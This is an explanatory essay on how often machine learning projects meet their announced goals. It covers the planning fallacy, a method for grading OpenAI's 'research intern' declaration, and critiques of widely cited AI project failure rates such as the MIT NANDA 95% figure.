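# How often machine learning projects meet their announced performance goals, and what the record implies for AGI forecasts

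## What an announced performance goal is and why the record matters

Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* recounts how Harpy, a speech-recognition system at Carnegie Mellon University, met an accuracy goal in September 1976 that a group of scientists had proposed five years earlier. The goal allowed the system to get the meaning wrong in up to 10% of a test, and Harpy did so in 5%, with a 1,011-word vocabulary. According to IBTimes UK's *From 1,500 Cars to Just 30*, Elon Musk told investors in July 2025 that Tesla would probably offer driverless rides to about half the US population by the end of the year, but the company ended up with roughly 30 active robotaxis in Austin and 130 in the San Francisco Bay Area.

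Both cases began with an announced goal, which is a public statement of what a system will do, made before anyone knows the result. Such a goal usually has a date and a threshold, the level of performance at which it counts as met. Harpy's goal had a number for each. Musk's had a date, a rough threshold and the hedge "probably", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026). Anyone who hears a new announcement like these would want to know how often earlier goals were met, and how late.

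### The technology and its tests

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns a task from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. To make a spam filter, for example, an engineer collects thousands of emails that people have marked as spam or not spam, and an algorithm adjusts the filter until its answers mostly match theirs. The engineer can't determine the filter's accuracy from its design and has to test it on emails it has not processed before, so a promise about its accuracy is a forecast of an experiment's result. Developers of the largest systems are in the same position. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, describes new abilities as often hard to predict even for the people building the models.

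Deep learning is machine learning that uses artificial neural networks with many layers, trained with large amounts of computing power. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a deep-learning model trained on huge quantities of text.

Developers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are an obvious place to set goals because they produce a number. But if the training data includes benchmark questions, the score goes up without any gain in ability. Even without this problem, scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice, because tests leave out unfamiliar interfaces, odd requests and much else that real work involves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evaluation gap".

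Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, but definitions differ enough to affect whether a given system qualifies. Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a forecast for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, requires programs that do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), requires only the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. On its scale of ten equally weighted abilities, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its GPT-5 scored 57%. A system that matched a well-educated adult but cost ten times the adult's wage would meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and fail Davidson's.

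### Technical, deployment and benefit goals

When a company announces that its system "will work", it may mean that the system will reach a certain score on a test (a technical goal), be in regular use (a deployment goal), or produce a gain in money, health or safety (a benefit goal). A project can meet its technical goal and still miss the other two.

A hypothetical company announces that within two years its model for reading chest X-rays will find 90% of the lung tumours in a test set, that 40 hospitals will use it daily, and that those hospitals will miss half as many tumours as before. Two years later, the model finds 93% of the tumours in the test set, which meets the technical goal, but only 6 hospitals use it. The other 34 lack the money or have not managed to connect the model to their image archives.

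Suppose that the hospitals' radiologists, working alone, find 88 of every 100 tumours. Suppose too that the model finds 93, as it did on the test set, which is a generous assumption. Of those 93, the radiologists would have found 86 anyway and missed 7. So the model can add at most 7 finds per 100 tumours, and only in the 6 hospitals that use it. If all 40 hospitals see equal numbers of patients, the gain across the group is 7 × 6/40, or about 1 tumour in 100. Misses fall from 12 to 11, but the company had promised 6. Even if every hospital used the model, the company might not keep its promise. If radiologists dismissed half of the model's correct extra warnings, misses would still be 8.5 per 100. The company could nevertheless truthfully announce that its model had beaten its accuracy target.

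Evidence about real radiology products similarly becomes scarcer beyond accuracy. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence in radiology*, 2025) looked for peer-reviewed papers on 173 AI products that had European certification by March 2023. They rated each paper on a six-level scale, from technical feasibility and accuracy, through the effect on doctors' decisions, to patients' health and costs to society. They found no papers for 34% of the products. For another 35%, the best evidence stopped at feasibility or accuracy, and the remaining 31% had at least one paper at a higher level.

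That 31% overstates the evidence of benefit to patients, because the third level includes studies of whether radiologists read images better with the software than without it, and better readings do not necessarily make patients healthier. The scale also doesn't measure deployment, so a product could have excellent papers and hardly any users. A product without a published paper may still work, since manufacturers have to supply clinical evidence to get their certificate, and the public cannot see that evidence.

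A later review, *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, covered 21 studies. Only one was a randomised trial, and none measured patient outcomes. Antonissen and colleagues point to two stronger breast-screening studies, MASAI and PRAIM, published after their cut-off date. But for most of these products, the available evidence is about accuracy rather than benefit to patients.

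### The planning fallacy and the outside view

A team that announces a goal knows its own project far better than any outsider, but there is good reason to think this knowledge can make its forecast worse. The argument goes back to *Intuitive Prediction*, a report that the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) wrote for the US Defense Department's research agency. They divided a forecaster's information into two kinds. Singular information concerns the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information concerns how similar cases turned out, such as the usual sales of novels. People rely mainly on singular information, even when it is limited and unreliable.

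This habit produces the planning fallacy, Kahneman and Tversky's name for the tendency to expect one's own project to go better and faster than similar projects have gone. Their example is a building that will open on time only if there are no strikes, late deliveries or unusual weather. Planners set each mishap aside because it is unlikely, but if ten independent mishaps each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Planners who add slack to the schedule rarely add enough, because they stay too close to the original date. Wishful thinking sometimes causes the error, but planners often make it even when they are penalized for underestimating.

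The remedy is for the forecaster to ask how long such projects usually take, instead of working through what could go wrong with this one. Kahneman later called this the outside view, and called reasoning from the plan itself the inside view. The outside view needs a reference class, which is a set of past cases the forecaster chooses as comparable, and a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in that set.

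*Beware the ‘inside view’* describes how Kahneman came upon the distinction. In the 1970s he led a team writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making for Israel's education ministry. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long it would take to finish a draft, and the guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, what had happened to comparable teams at the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. His own guess had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The team finished eight years later, and the ministry never used the book.

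The story is weak evidence, because Fox was recalling a few cases on the spot and Kahneman himself calls the accuracy of the forecast a fluke. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) measured the effect in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. The students' best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but those who finished took 55.5 days on average. Only 29.7% met their own date. When the students had to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, their guesses averaged 48.6 days, and slightly more than half still took longer than they had guessed.

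In the same paper, students who predicted they would take longer did take longer, with a correlation of 0.77. So an announced date can be far too early and still carry information, and an outsider does better to push it back than to ignore it. In a later experiment from the paper, the bias disappeared when the researchers told students to connect their past experience with the new prediction. Knowing about earlier delays was apparently not enough unless students used that knowledge when predicting.

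A public announcement about an AI product differs from a private guess about a thesis. Buehler and colleagues note that promoters of large government projects may deliberately make their estimates too optimistic to win approval, and a company seeking investors has a similar motive. Whether the optimism is sincere may not matter to someone who only wants to know how much delay to expect beyond an announced date, because a record of past announcements includes both sincere and deliberate optimism.

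Kahneman and Tversky wanted forecasters to use both the average for the reference class and what they know about the particular case. In their procedure, the final prediction falls between that average and the forecaster's own impression, and it moves closer to the average as outcomes become harder to predict. They acknowledged that nobody had yet evaluated the procedure systematically.

The harder problem is choosing the class. A broad class supplies plenty of cases but mixes unlike things, while a narrow one resembles the case at hand but may have too few examples to show the range of outcomes. Some questions have almost no comparable past cases, and their example was the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. As a partial solution, they suggested comparing development projects in different technologies by the percentage by which each overran its budget. This is easier than comparing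 their costs, because the overrun reflects how realistic the planners were. A record of machine learning goals is worth assembling for the same reason. Harpy and a robotaxi are very different systems, but each had a target and a deadline, so we can check whether the builders of each met them.

### Why AGI forecasters want the record

AI laboratories now publish dated goals for systems that come close to some definitions of AGI. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (Engadget, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". Fortune (2026) also attributed the result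 to the company's own metrics.

OpenAI describes the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The same post reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. That is compatible with "under human direction", but it shows that the wording leaves the grader a lot of discretion in deciding whether the goal has been met.

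A forecaster who accepts OpenAI's March 2028 date adopts the company's inside view, while one who ignores it discards whatever the company knows. To discount the date sensibly, a forecaster needs two figures from comparable goals. The on-time rate is the share met by their deadlines, and the eventual rate is the share met by the time they were last checked. Suppose the on-time rate were 30%. If the eventual rate were 80%, a missed deadline would usually mean delay. If it were 35%, a missed deadline would usually mean that the goal was still unmet at the last check, and the forecaster would have to treat the 2028 date very differently.

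Forecasters have had to rely on less direct comparisons. Davidson took the outside view of AGI, using four reference classes: ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build, technologies that transformed work and society, other exciting technologies now in development, and notable mathematical conjectures. None of them consists of goals that AI developers announced and dated. He treats his result as a starting point to adjust up or down using evidence about AI itself, and the developers' record of meeting or missing their goals is such evidence.

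No complete register of machine learning goals and their outcomes seems to exist. It would have to record each goal on the day it was announced, with its threshold and target date, and later add the result even if the developer didn't report it. Without such a register, goals that companies quietly drop are easier to overlook than the successes they publicize.

The nearest equivalent is much smaller in scale. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with predictions for the coming year and grades them in the next edition. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. For the 2025 predictions alone, giving half credit raises the rate from 20% to 45%. These are one publisher's forecasts about the whole field, graded by that same publisher, so they cannot stand in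 for projects' own goals.

The record therefore has to come from separate areas, and the quality of the evidence varies a good deal. Some government research programmes set numerical targets and had outsiders check the results. In medicine, researchers can test a finished model on patients from another hospital. Surveys of company projects depend on what respondents call a success, and carmakers' promises are recorded mainly in earnings calls and press reports. OpenAI itself judged whether it had met its goal of building an AI research intern. An average across all of these would be hard to interpret.

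## How to grade a project against its goal

When OpenAI declared that it had built an automated research intern, outsiders couldn't simply check the claim, because nobody had specified beforehand what such an intern must be able to do. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, try to prevent this problem with resolution criteria, which define what counts as the event happening. A trader can still predict an event correctly and lose the bet on a technicality, and Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* records traders' rude name for someone this happens to. OpenAI published no resolution criteria with its goal, so a grader has to reconstruct them from what the company said at the time.

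The same steps work for any announced goal:

1. Copy the goal in the developer's own words from the earliest source, and note the date.
2. Extract five items: the measure (what the developer will count), the threshold, the test conditions (which tasks or data, what equipment, how much human help), the deadline, and the judge (who decides whether the system has passed).
3. Write "undefined" next to any item the developer left open, and don't fill the gap from later statements.
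4. Collect the outcome as it stood at the deadline, and note who measured it.
5. Grade the goal as met, met late, partly met, missed or not gradable.
6. Enter later changes to the goal separately, with their dates, and leave the first entry alone.

Suppose the hypothetical chest X-ray company had promised that by the end of 2027 its model would find 90% of the tumours in a named set of X-rays, with false alarms for at most 10% of healthy patients. The limit on false alarms matters because a model that flagged every X-ray would find every tumour. If the model meets both targets in time, the grade is "met", and if it meets them in 2028, the grade is "met late". If it finds 93% of the tumours but raises false alarms for 20% of healthy patients, the grade is "partly met" because it meets only one target. If it has met neither target by the last check, the grade is "missed", though a later check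 may change that to "met late". If the company had promised only "expert-level performance", the goal could not be graded because no result would settle whether the model had met it.

### OpenAI's goal as first stated

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced a goal of having "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by September 2026, using a significant amount of computing power (OpenAI, 2025). He warned that the dates might be quite wrong, and Sam Altman added that OpenAI had set goals before and "missed them miserably".

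The next day Altman wrote a summary, which Kellogg (2025) reproduces in *Bluesky Thread*. In it he calls the intern an internal goal, describes it as "running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs" (the chips that train and run AI models), and warns again that the company might totally fail. The warnings are worth recording because they indicate how confident OpenAI was, but they don't change the grade, since a goal announced with doubts can still be met or missed.

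Even reports made soon after an announcement can differ from it. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* said the intern was meant to significantly accelerate human scientific research. Pachocki had spoken only of OpenAI's own researchers, so a grader working from the article would hold the company to a much larger promise. Reports can also get the date wrong. One online transcript of the livestream is dated 25 November 2025, four weeks late, while *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research safety*, a LessWrong forum post, gives the correct date.

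The five items for October 2025, beside what OpenAI said when it declared the goal met, look like this:

| Item | Announcement, October 2025 | Declaration, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Whether the interns "meaningfully accelerate" OpenAI's researchers | Whether the system can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days |
| Threshold | Undefined | Undefined |
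| Test conditions | Hundreds of thousands of GPUs; tasks and amount of human help undefined | Human direction, of no stated amount; no number of GPUs |
| Deadline | "By September" 2026 | Declared met on 6 September 2026 |
| Judge | Undefined | OpenAI |

The deadline is also ambiguous, because "by September" can mean before the month begins or before it ends. This makes little difference here, since most of OpenAI's evidence dates from August or earlier. For a goal due "by 2027", the two readings would put the deadline a year apart.

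The larger change is in what the goal measures. In October it was close to a benefit goal, because it was about researchers getting more done. By September it had become a technical goal about what the system can do. An agent that completed a three-day task would meet the September definition even if a researcher then needed three days to check the work and so saved no time.

In March 2026, six months before the declaration, Pachocki was already defining the intern by tasks that would take a person a few days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. The record should include this change of measure with its date. The timing makes it less likely that OpenAI fitted its definition to its results, although by March it also knew much better than in October what its systems could do.

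### The evidence for the declaration

The figure that attracted the most attention was 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI calculated it by adding up the time that AI agents ran across its research organisation in mid-August, converting the total to eight-hour days, and comparing it with the human labour in the same organisation. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) converts the figure to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, counting every agent's hours even when several run at once. A researcher who runs four agents for 6.2 hours each reaches that total, whether or not the agents finish their tasks.

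So the figure measures how much OpenAI uses agents, not what they achieve. But Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as more than three days of research output per human day. If that were right, OpenAI's output would have grown enormously over one summer, because before June total agent runtime was below total human labour. OpenAI cautions that research as a whole probably won't speed up as fast as its metrics.

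Spending is also a measure of use. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per active experimenter is a closer measure of output, and in August it was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot, and more chips would allow more experiments even without better agents.

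The evidence closest to the definition comes from tasks that researchers actually gave to agents. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably need. Success rates generally rose between January and July. OpenAI gives a figure on human intervention for tasks of four to eight hours but none for longer tasks, although the definition includes tasks of a few days.

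OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose an agent clearly succeeds at 40 out of 100 tasks, clearly fails at 20, and has an uncertain outcome on the other 40. Its published success rate would be 40 out of 60, or 67%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 80%. An outsider can't tell how wide this range is for OpenAI's agents without knowing how many tasks OpenAI excluded.

In November the company reported more specifically that its agents had completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, adds that they did so without human help, and that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

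These numbers came too late to support a declaration made in September. Because success rates had been rising over the year, the numbers also make it doubtful that in September the agents could have handled most tasks lasting a few days without help. This inference isn't certain, because researchers may have been giving the agents harder tasks by November.

### Whether OpenAI met the goal

The argument for "met" rests largely on the word "intern". Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that interns need managing, so a system that needs frequent human intervention can still fit the name. In the livestream, Pachocki reserved full automation for the goal due in March 2028. Researchers also seem to have been getting real help. Attendance fell at sessions where OpenAI's teams helped researchers troubleshoot their experiments, and one team stopped holding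 them. Pachocki had already said in March that AI could do over a weekend experiments that once took him a week of coding, though he would not let it design a whole complex system. OpenAI also made its declaration within the month it had named.

The first argument for "not gradable" is that OpenAI set no threshold. It never said how much faster its researchers had to become, and its later definition gives no required success rate for the system. OpenAI comes closest to reporting on the original measure when it remarks that many of its staff have the impression that agents are meaningfully accelerating research. That impression may be correct, but the company doesn't estimate how long the same projects would have taken without agents. Gear Live mainly complains that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and awarded the grade, and that nobody outside the company can check the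 work.

Mantic's *AI for AI 1*, a copy of a question from the prediction site Manifold, offers a rather different definition of "intern-level" from outside OpenAI. It lists what a model should be able to do for someone who would otherwise hire an intern. The model should turn a paper into a runnable rough draft of the code, try out settings for an existing model, and plot how training went. Most of this work takes much less time than a research task of several days. Traders gave a 75% chance that such a model would exist by the start of 2026, only two months after OpenAI announced its goal. By this definition, OpenAI's goal may have been nearly met when it was announced.

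The better grade is "not gradable", because it seems that no result would have forced OpenAI to report a miss. If agents had completed a fifth of the multi-day tasks instead of half, the company could still have said truthfully that its system "can" carry them out. The record should also state that OpenAI declared the goal met, under a definition that Pachocki had given in March. This grade doesn't imply that the system is weak or that OpenAI acted in bad faith.

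OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by defining its goal in a sentence or two. For example, it could have promised that by 30 September 2026 its system would complete at least 50 of 100 research tasks, with no more than two human interventions per task. Each task would be one that takes a skilled researcher two to four days, and researchers from outside the company would choose the tasks and score the results. A system that completed 49 would then have missed the goal, however useful it was.

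Goals that are too vague to grade should stay in the count. Suppose a developer announces ten goals. It meets four and misses three, and the other three are too vague to grade. Its success rate is then between 40% and 70%. Dropping the vague goals gives 4 out of 7, or 57%, but that is a fair estimate only if vague goals are met as often as clear ones. They may well be met less often, because a developer that doubts it will succeed has a reason to be vague.

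### How the choice of measure changes a grade

Two graders can disagree about whether a project met a numerical goal if they compute the score differently. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four closely related questions.

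The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When one success in four tries was enough, they scored 100%. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the related questions in a family, they averaged 86%, and the best reached 92.4%. Some drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gives four correct answers in a row only 89% of the time (0.97⁴).

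If the developers of these five models had each promised "95% on simple questions", all five would have met the goal when graded on a single try, but none when graded on consistency. The right score depends on the promised use. Someone chatting with a model can often notice a silly answer and ask again, so the single-try score describes that experience fairly well. A company that lets a model process invoices overnight with nobody watching needs the consistency score.

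Test conditions also affect the result. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This makes the exam harder than a random selection of easy questions, on which all the scores would probably be higher. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, so a developer who promised results for text alone would face an easier test.

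Chance can also decide a grade, even when the measure and the questions stay the same. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested how well AI systems find the root causes of faults. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used a weaker model called Luna to work through the same cases three times, and got 62%, 69% and 76% right. If the goal had been 70%, it would have failed twice and passed once, and its average of 69% would have just missed. A developer could report only the 76% run without falsifying any results.

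Luna got roughly a third of the cases right in some runs and wrong in others. For Sol, a stronger model, the share was 7–8%, so luck matters less for better systems. A grader should still find out how many times the developer ran the test and whether the published score is the average or the best. If the developer won't say, a result a few points above the threshold is weak evidence that the project met its goal.

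### Partial credit

Some goals are only partly met, and a grader who adds up results across many goals needs a rule for how much credit to give them. The State of AI Report's scorecard of yearly predictions is an example of one such rule in use, although it grades observers' forecasts rather than developers' goals.

Each prediction names an event, a threshold and a deadline about a year away. The next edition grades the prediction as originally worded and gives a one-line justification. A "partial" is a prediction that got the direction right, but the event was smaller than predicted, a different company or country brought it about, or the outcome narrowly missed the threshold. The two overall success rates differ because they treat partials differently. Counting only the 33 hits out of 69 predictions gives 48%, and adding half credit for the 13 partials gives 57%. Full credit would give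 67%.

Similar percentages can come from different mixes of results. The predictions from 2021 scored 50%, with four hits, four misses and no partials. Those from 2025 scored 45% with half credit for partials, from two hits, five partials and three misses. Publishing all three counts lets readers apply whichever scoring rule they prefer. It also shows how much of a score depends on partials, which leave the most room for judgement and which the State of AI Report itself advises readers to treat with suspicion.

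A developer's goals should be graded more strictly, so if only a rival builds what a company promised, the company has missed its goal. A result just short of a single numerical threshold should also count as a miss, with the shortfall noted, because otherwise the grader needs a second threshold for what is close enough. "Partly met" is best kept for goals with several stated conditions, only some of which the system satisfied.

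Lateness needs its own grade because many misses are goals that were met late. In 2023 the State of AI Report predicted that some group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. It graded this as a miss a year later, but spending has since passed that threshold. Earlier, in 2018, it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. That was a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. The report's scorecard has a one-year limit, so both predictions remain misses, and its 48% success rate counts only predictions that came true on time. With a "met late" grade, it could also show the share that eventually came true, including these two.

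## How to read surveys of failed company AI projects

Companies seldom announce goals for their internal AI projects, so outsiders usually can't check whether the goals were met, and most of the evidence comes from surveys of managers and engineers. The best-known failure rates (80%, 85%, 87% and 95%) are similar but don't confirm one another, because they refer to different things and some aren't based on any count.

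To interpret a reported success or failure rate, a reader needs to know its denominator (the full set of projects, companies or people counted) and how the survey defined success. Many surveys ask about a deployment goal, such as whether a project moved from a pilot (a limited trial inside the organisation) into production (regular use). Others ask about a benefit goal, such as whether the project earned back its cost.

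### The origins of 85%, 87% and 80%

In February 2018 the research and advisory firm Gartner (2018) predicted that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in the data, the algorithms or the teams in charge. Gartner published no data to support the forecast. A project can also produce errors without failing. For example, most people would rather have a spam filter that sometimes blocks a genuine email than no filter at all.

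Numerous articles then reported that 85% of AI projects fail, according to Packt's *Avoiding AI failure*. These articles presented Gartner's forecast of errors as a measured failure rate. The International Institute for Analytics' *On AI, Deflate Both the Positive and Negative Hype* describes a white paper that did the same with no other evidence, and adds that nobody had studied even a systematic sample of AI projects to see how many fail.

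The number may be older. *Solving The Last Mile Problem For Data Science Project Success* (TheWAY, 2019) reports that a Gartner analyst said in 2017 that about 85% of data science projects were failing, a year after the firm had estimated 60%.

Seven months after its forecast, Gartner (2018) released survey results that suggested the opposite. Of 307 digital commerce organisations using or piloting AI, about 70% called their AI projects very or extremely successful. These respondents were rating their own work in a single line of business, so 70% is probably too high as a general estimate, but it is at least based on actual projects.

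The claim that 87% of data science projects don't reach production usually traces back to VentureBeat (2019), an article about a conference panel with executives from IBM and the clothing company Gap. The reporter asks why only 13% of projects make it into production and gives no source for the number. IBM (2021), in an advertisement for a webcast, attributed the 13% to "a study by VentureBeat AI", although the article describes no study.

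One possible source is a 2017 survey by the consultancy Rexer Analytics, in which 13% of data scientists said their models always got deployed. VentureBeat doesn't mention this survey, and the match may be a coincidence. If it is the source, someone mistook a share of people for a share of projects. Suppose 13 of 100 data scientists deploy every model they build, the other 87 deploy half of theirs, and all build the same number. Then 56.5% of the models reach production, not 13%.

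The VentureBeat article also shows why reaching production does not mean a project succeeded. One of Gap's early data science projects was an algorithm for deciding which clothing sizes to stock. An engineer rewrote it in another programming language and put it into use. It was then broken for three and a half years before the company noticed, although a survey of deployment would have counted it as a success.

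The claim that more than 80% of AI projects fail gets its authority from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. RAND's 2024 report, *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, is based on interviews with 65 experienced data scientists and engineers about why projects fail. The report introduces the 80% figure with the words "by some estimates", as quoted in the article *AI Apocalypse*. The researchers were repeating other people's estimates, and their interviews could not have produced a failure rate.

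Some vendors' pages credit RAND with a more exact figure, 80.3% of 2,400 projects. MyBusinessFuture's *RAND und Gartner enthüllen Produktivitätslücke* gives the 80.3% and names a 2025 RAND report called "Why AI Projects Fail". No such report seems to exist, and the figure doesn't fit RAND's 2024 study, which devotes 20 pages to interviews in industry and academia and has no section on a project count. *The AI Failure Pattern Library* (Sneider, 2026) credits a set of more than 2,400 company AI initiatives to the consultancy Pertama Partners and lists RAND's 80% separately. Someone probably attributed the consultancy's sample to RAND by mistake.

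Several of these errors can occur on one page. Dataconomy's *Why 84 percent of AI projects fail and its not the technology* (2025) has a subheading saying that 90% of pilots never reach production, directly above a Gartner figure that 48% of them do. The same list includes a 147% rise in AI project abandonment in one year. That number matches a survey by S&P Global (2025), in which the share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives before production rose from 17% to 42%, an increase of 147%. But S&P Global counted companies, not projects, so the number of abandoned projects may have risen by much more or much less.

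The S&P Global survey of more than 1,000 respondents in North America and Europe shows why abandonment rates should be read alongside adoption rates, since both rose together. The average organisation scrapped 46% of its proofs of concept, which are small tests of whether an idea can work, according to CIO Dive (2025). S&P Global also found that, over the same year, the share of AI-investing organisations using generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, rose from 41% to 60%. A company that tests ten ideas and keeps three has abandoned most of its initiatives, but it has more working systems than a company that tests one idea and keeps it. Proofs of concept are also meant to let companies discard bad ideas cheaply.

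### The 95% figure from MIT's NANDA project

In August 2025, the news that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing spread quickly and unsettled investors, according to Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025). Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) reported the figure in *The GenAI Divide*, which they wrote for NANDA, a project with roots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops protocols for networks of AI agents.

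The main evidence is a chart of how far organisations had got with two kinds of tool. General-purpose tools are chatbots such as ChatGPT. Task-specific tools are systems a company builds or buys for a particular job, such as reviewing contracts. The last row below is calculated from the others.

| Stage | General-purpose tools | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% of organisations | 60% |
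| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |
| Successes as a share of those that piloted | 80% | 25% |

Out of every 100 organisations, 60 looked into task-specific tools, 20 ran a pilot, and 5 ended up with a successful system. Of the other 95, 80 never ran a pilot. Among the 20 that did, the failure rate was 75%. The podcast host Robert Wiblin (2026) compares the 95% figure to a claim that 95% of people on a dating app have failing marriages, when 80% of them have never been on a date.

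The press repeated a mistake in the report itself, where Challapally and colleagues write of a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions". In their summary, they also state that 95% of organisations get zero return and that 5% of integrated pilots are extracting millions in value. The chart supports neither statement, because a tool can bring some return without reaching the chart's standard of success. Raynovich writes in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* that Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, read the report several times and found no further support for the 95%.

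Raynovich's own firm has collected more than 130 case studies in which companies cite gains from AI. He admits that the collection favours successes, so it can't show how often projects succeed either. But it is evidence against the idea that hardly any companies get a return.

The sample was small. Challapally and colleagues interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI initiatives. They say the chart's figures come from individual interviews, which suggests the percentages are out of 52 organisations. If so, the 20% with pilots would be about 10 organisations, and the 5% that succeeded would be 2 or 3.

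A 95% interval gives the range of underlying success rates that are plausible given such a result. By the standard exact method, 2 successes in 10 give an interval from 3% to 56%, and 3 in 10 give one from 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 56%, for instance, only about one in 40 sets of ten pilots would have two or fewer successes. We therefore can't tell from these data whether pilots of task-specific tools nearly always fail or succeed more often than not. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they assume a random sample, and the authors acknowledge that organisations willing to discuss their AI problems may differ from the rest.

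Better numbers may exist. The interviewers' questionnaire asked each executive how many pilots the organisation had launched since January 2024 and how many of them it had deployed at scale. The totals across the 52 organisations would give a success rate per pilot, but the report doesn't include them.

Readers of the news coverage had little chance of noticing how small the sample was. Estrada (2025), whose Fortune article made the report famous, wrote that it consisted of 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. Wiblin says that the report was not publicly available when her article spread, and that the link to it led to a request form. Sneider still repeated the larger numbers in March 2026, citing Estrada's article.

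Challapally and colleagues define success in two ways. Beside the chart, a tool counts as successful if users or executives have remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, success means deployment beyond the pilot with measurable performance indicators, and they say they measured return on investment six months after the pilot. Large companies in the study took nine months or longer to go from pilot to full implementation, so a project on the usual schedule could count as a failure at six months. They acknowledge that their observation period may understate success.

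Wiblin calls this an insanely high bar, and he is right that a tool with slow or modest benefits would fail to meet it. But his claim that a quarter of the pilots rapidly turned a profit overstates how many demonstrably made money, because a user's remark about a lasting gain in productivity was enough to count as success.

Another result in the report is hard to reconcile with either 5% or 25%. Tools developed with outside partners reportedly reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools built internally about 33% of the time, so the overall rate should be at least 33%. "Deployment" may be a lower standard than "successfully implemented". Or the percentages may not be success rates, because the table labels them as shares of deployments and they add up to almost 100%. If only three tools were successfully deployed, two developed with outside partners and one built internally, the shares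 would be 67% and 33%. Readers can't check this explanation because the report gives no counts, but the ambiguity makes the advice to buy rather than build unreliable.

That advice also suits the authors. They blame stalled pilots on tools that don't learn or remember, recommend AI agents instead, and name NANDA among the frameworks that will make such agents possible. Wiblin describes the four authors as an MIT professor and a postdoctoral fellow working on agent frameworks, a Microsoft product manager who works on agents, and the founder of a start-up that sells them. Fortune also raised the possible incentive but saw no indication that NANDA had skewed its survey.

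Some of the report's findings are better supported. Among organisations that ran pilots, chatbots succeeded far more often than task-specific tools. In a sample of 52 organisations, about 21 of the 26 that piloted chatbots succeeded, compared with 2 or 3 of the 10 that piloted task-specific tools. Chance alone would rarely produce so wide a gap. But the report gives its strict criterion only for task-specific tools, so part of the gap may come from judging chatbots more leniently. The report also found that workers used personal AI tools for their jobs at over 90% of the companies surveyed, while only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. A survey of official projects leaves out any benefit from this personal use.

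It also seems that few companies were making large gains from AI in 2025. Sneider lists a survey of 1,250 firms by the consultancy BCG, in which 5% were creating substantial value at scale and 60% were creating no material value. In a McKinsey survey of 1,993 respondents, 39% reported some effect on operating profit, and about 6% reported a considerable effect. These figures are shares of companies, so they don't directly measure how many projects succeed.

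### Surveys with clearer questions

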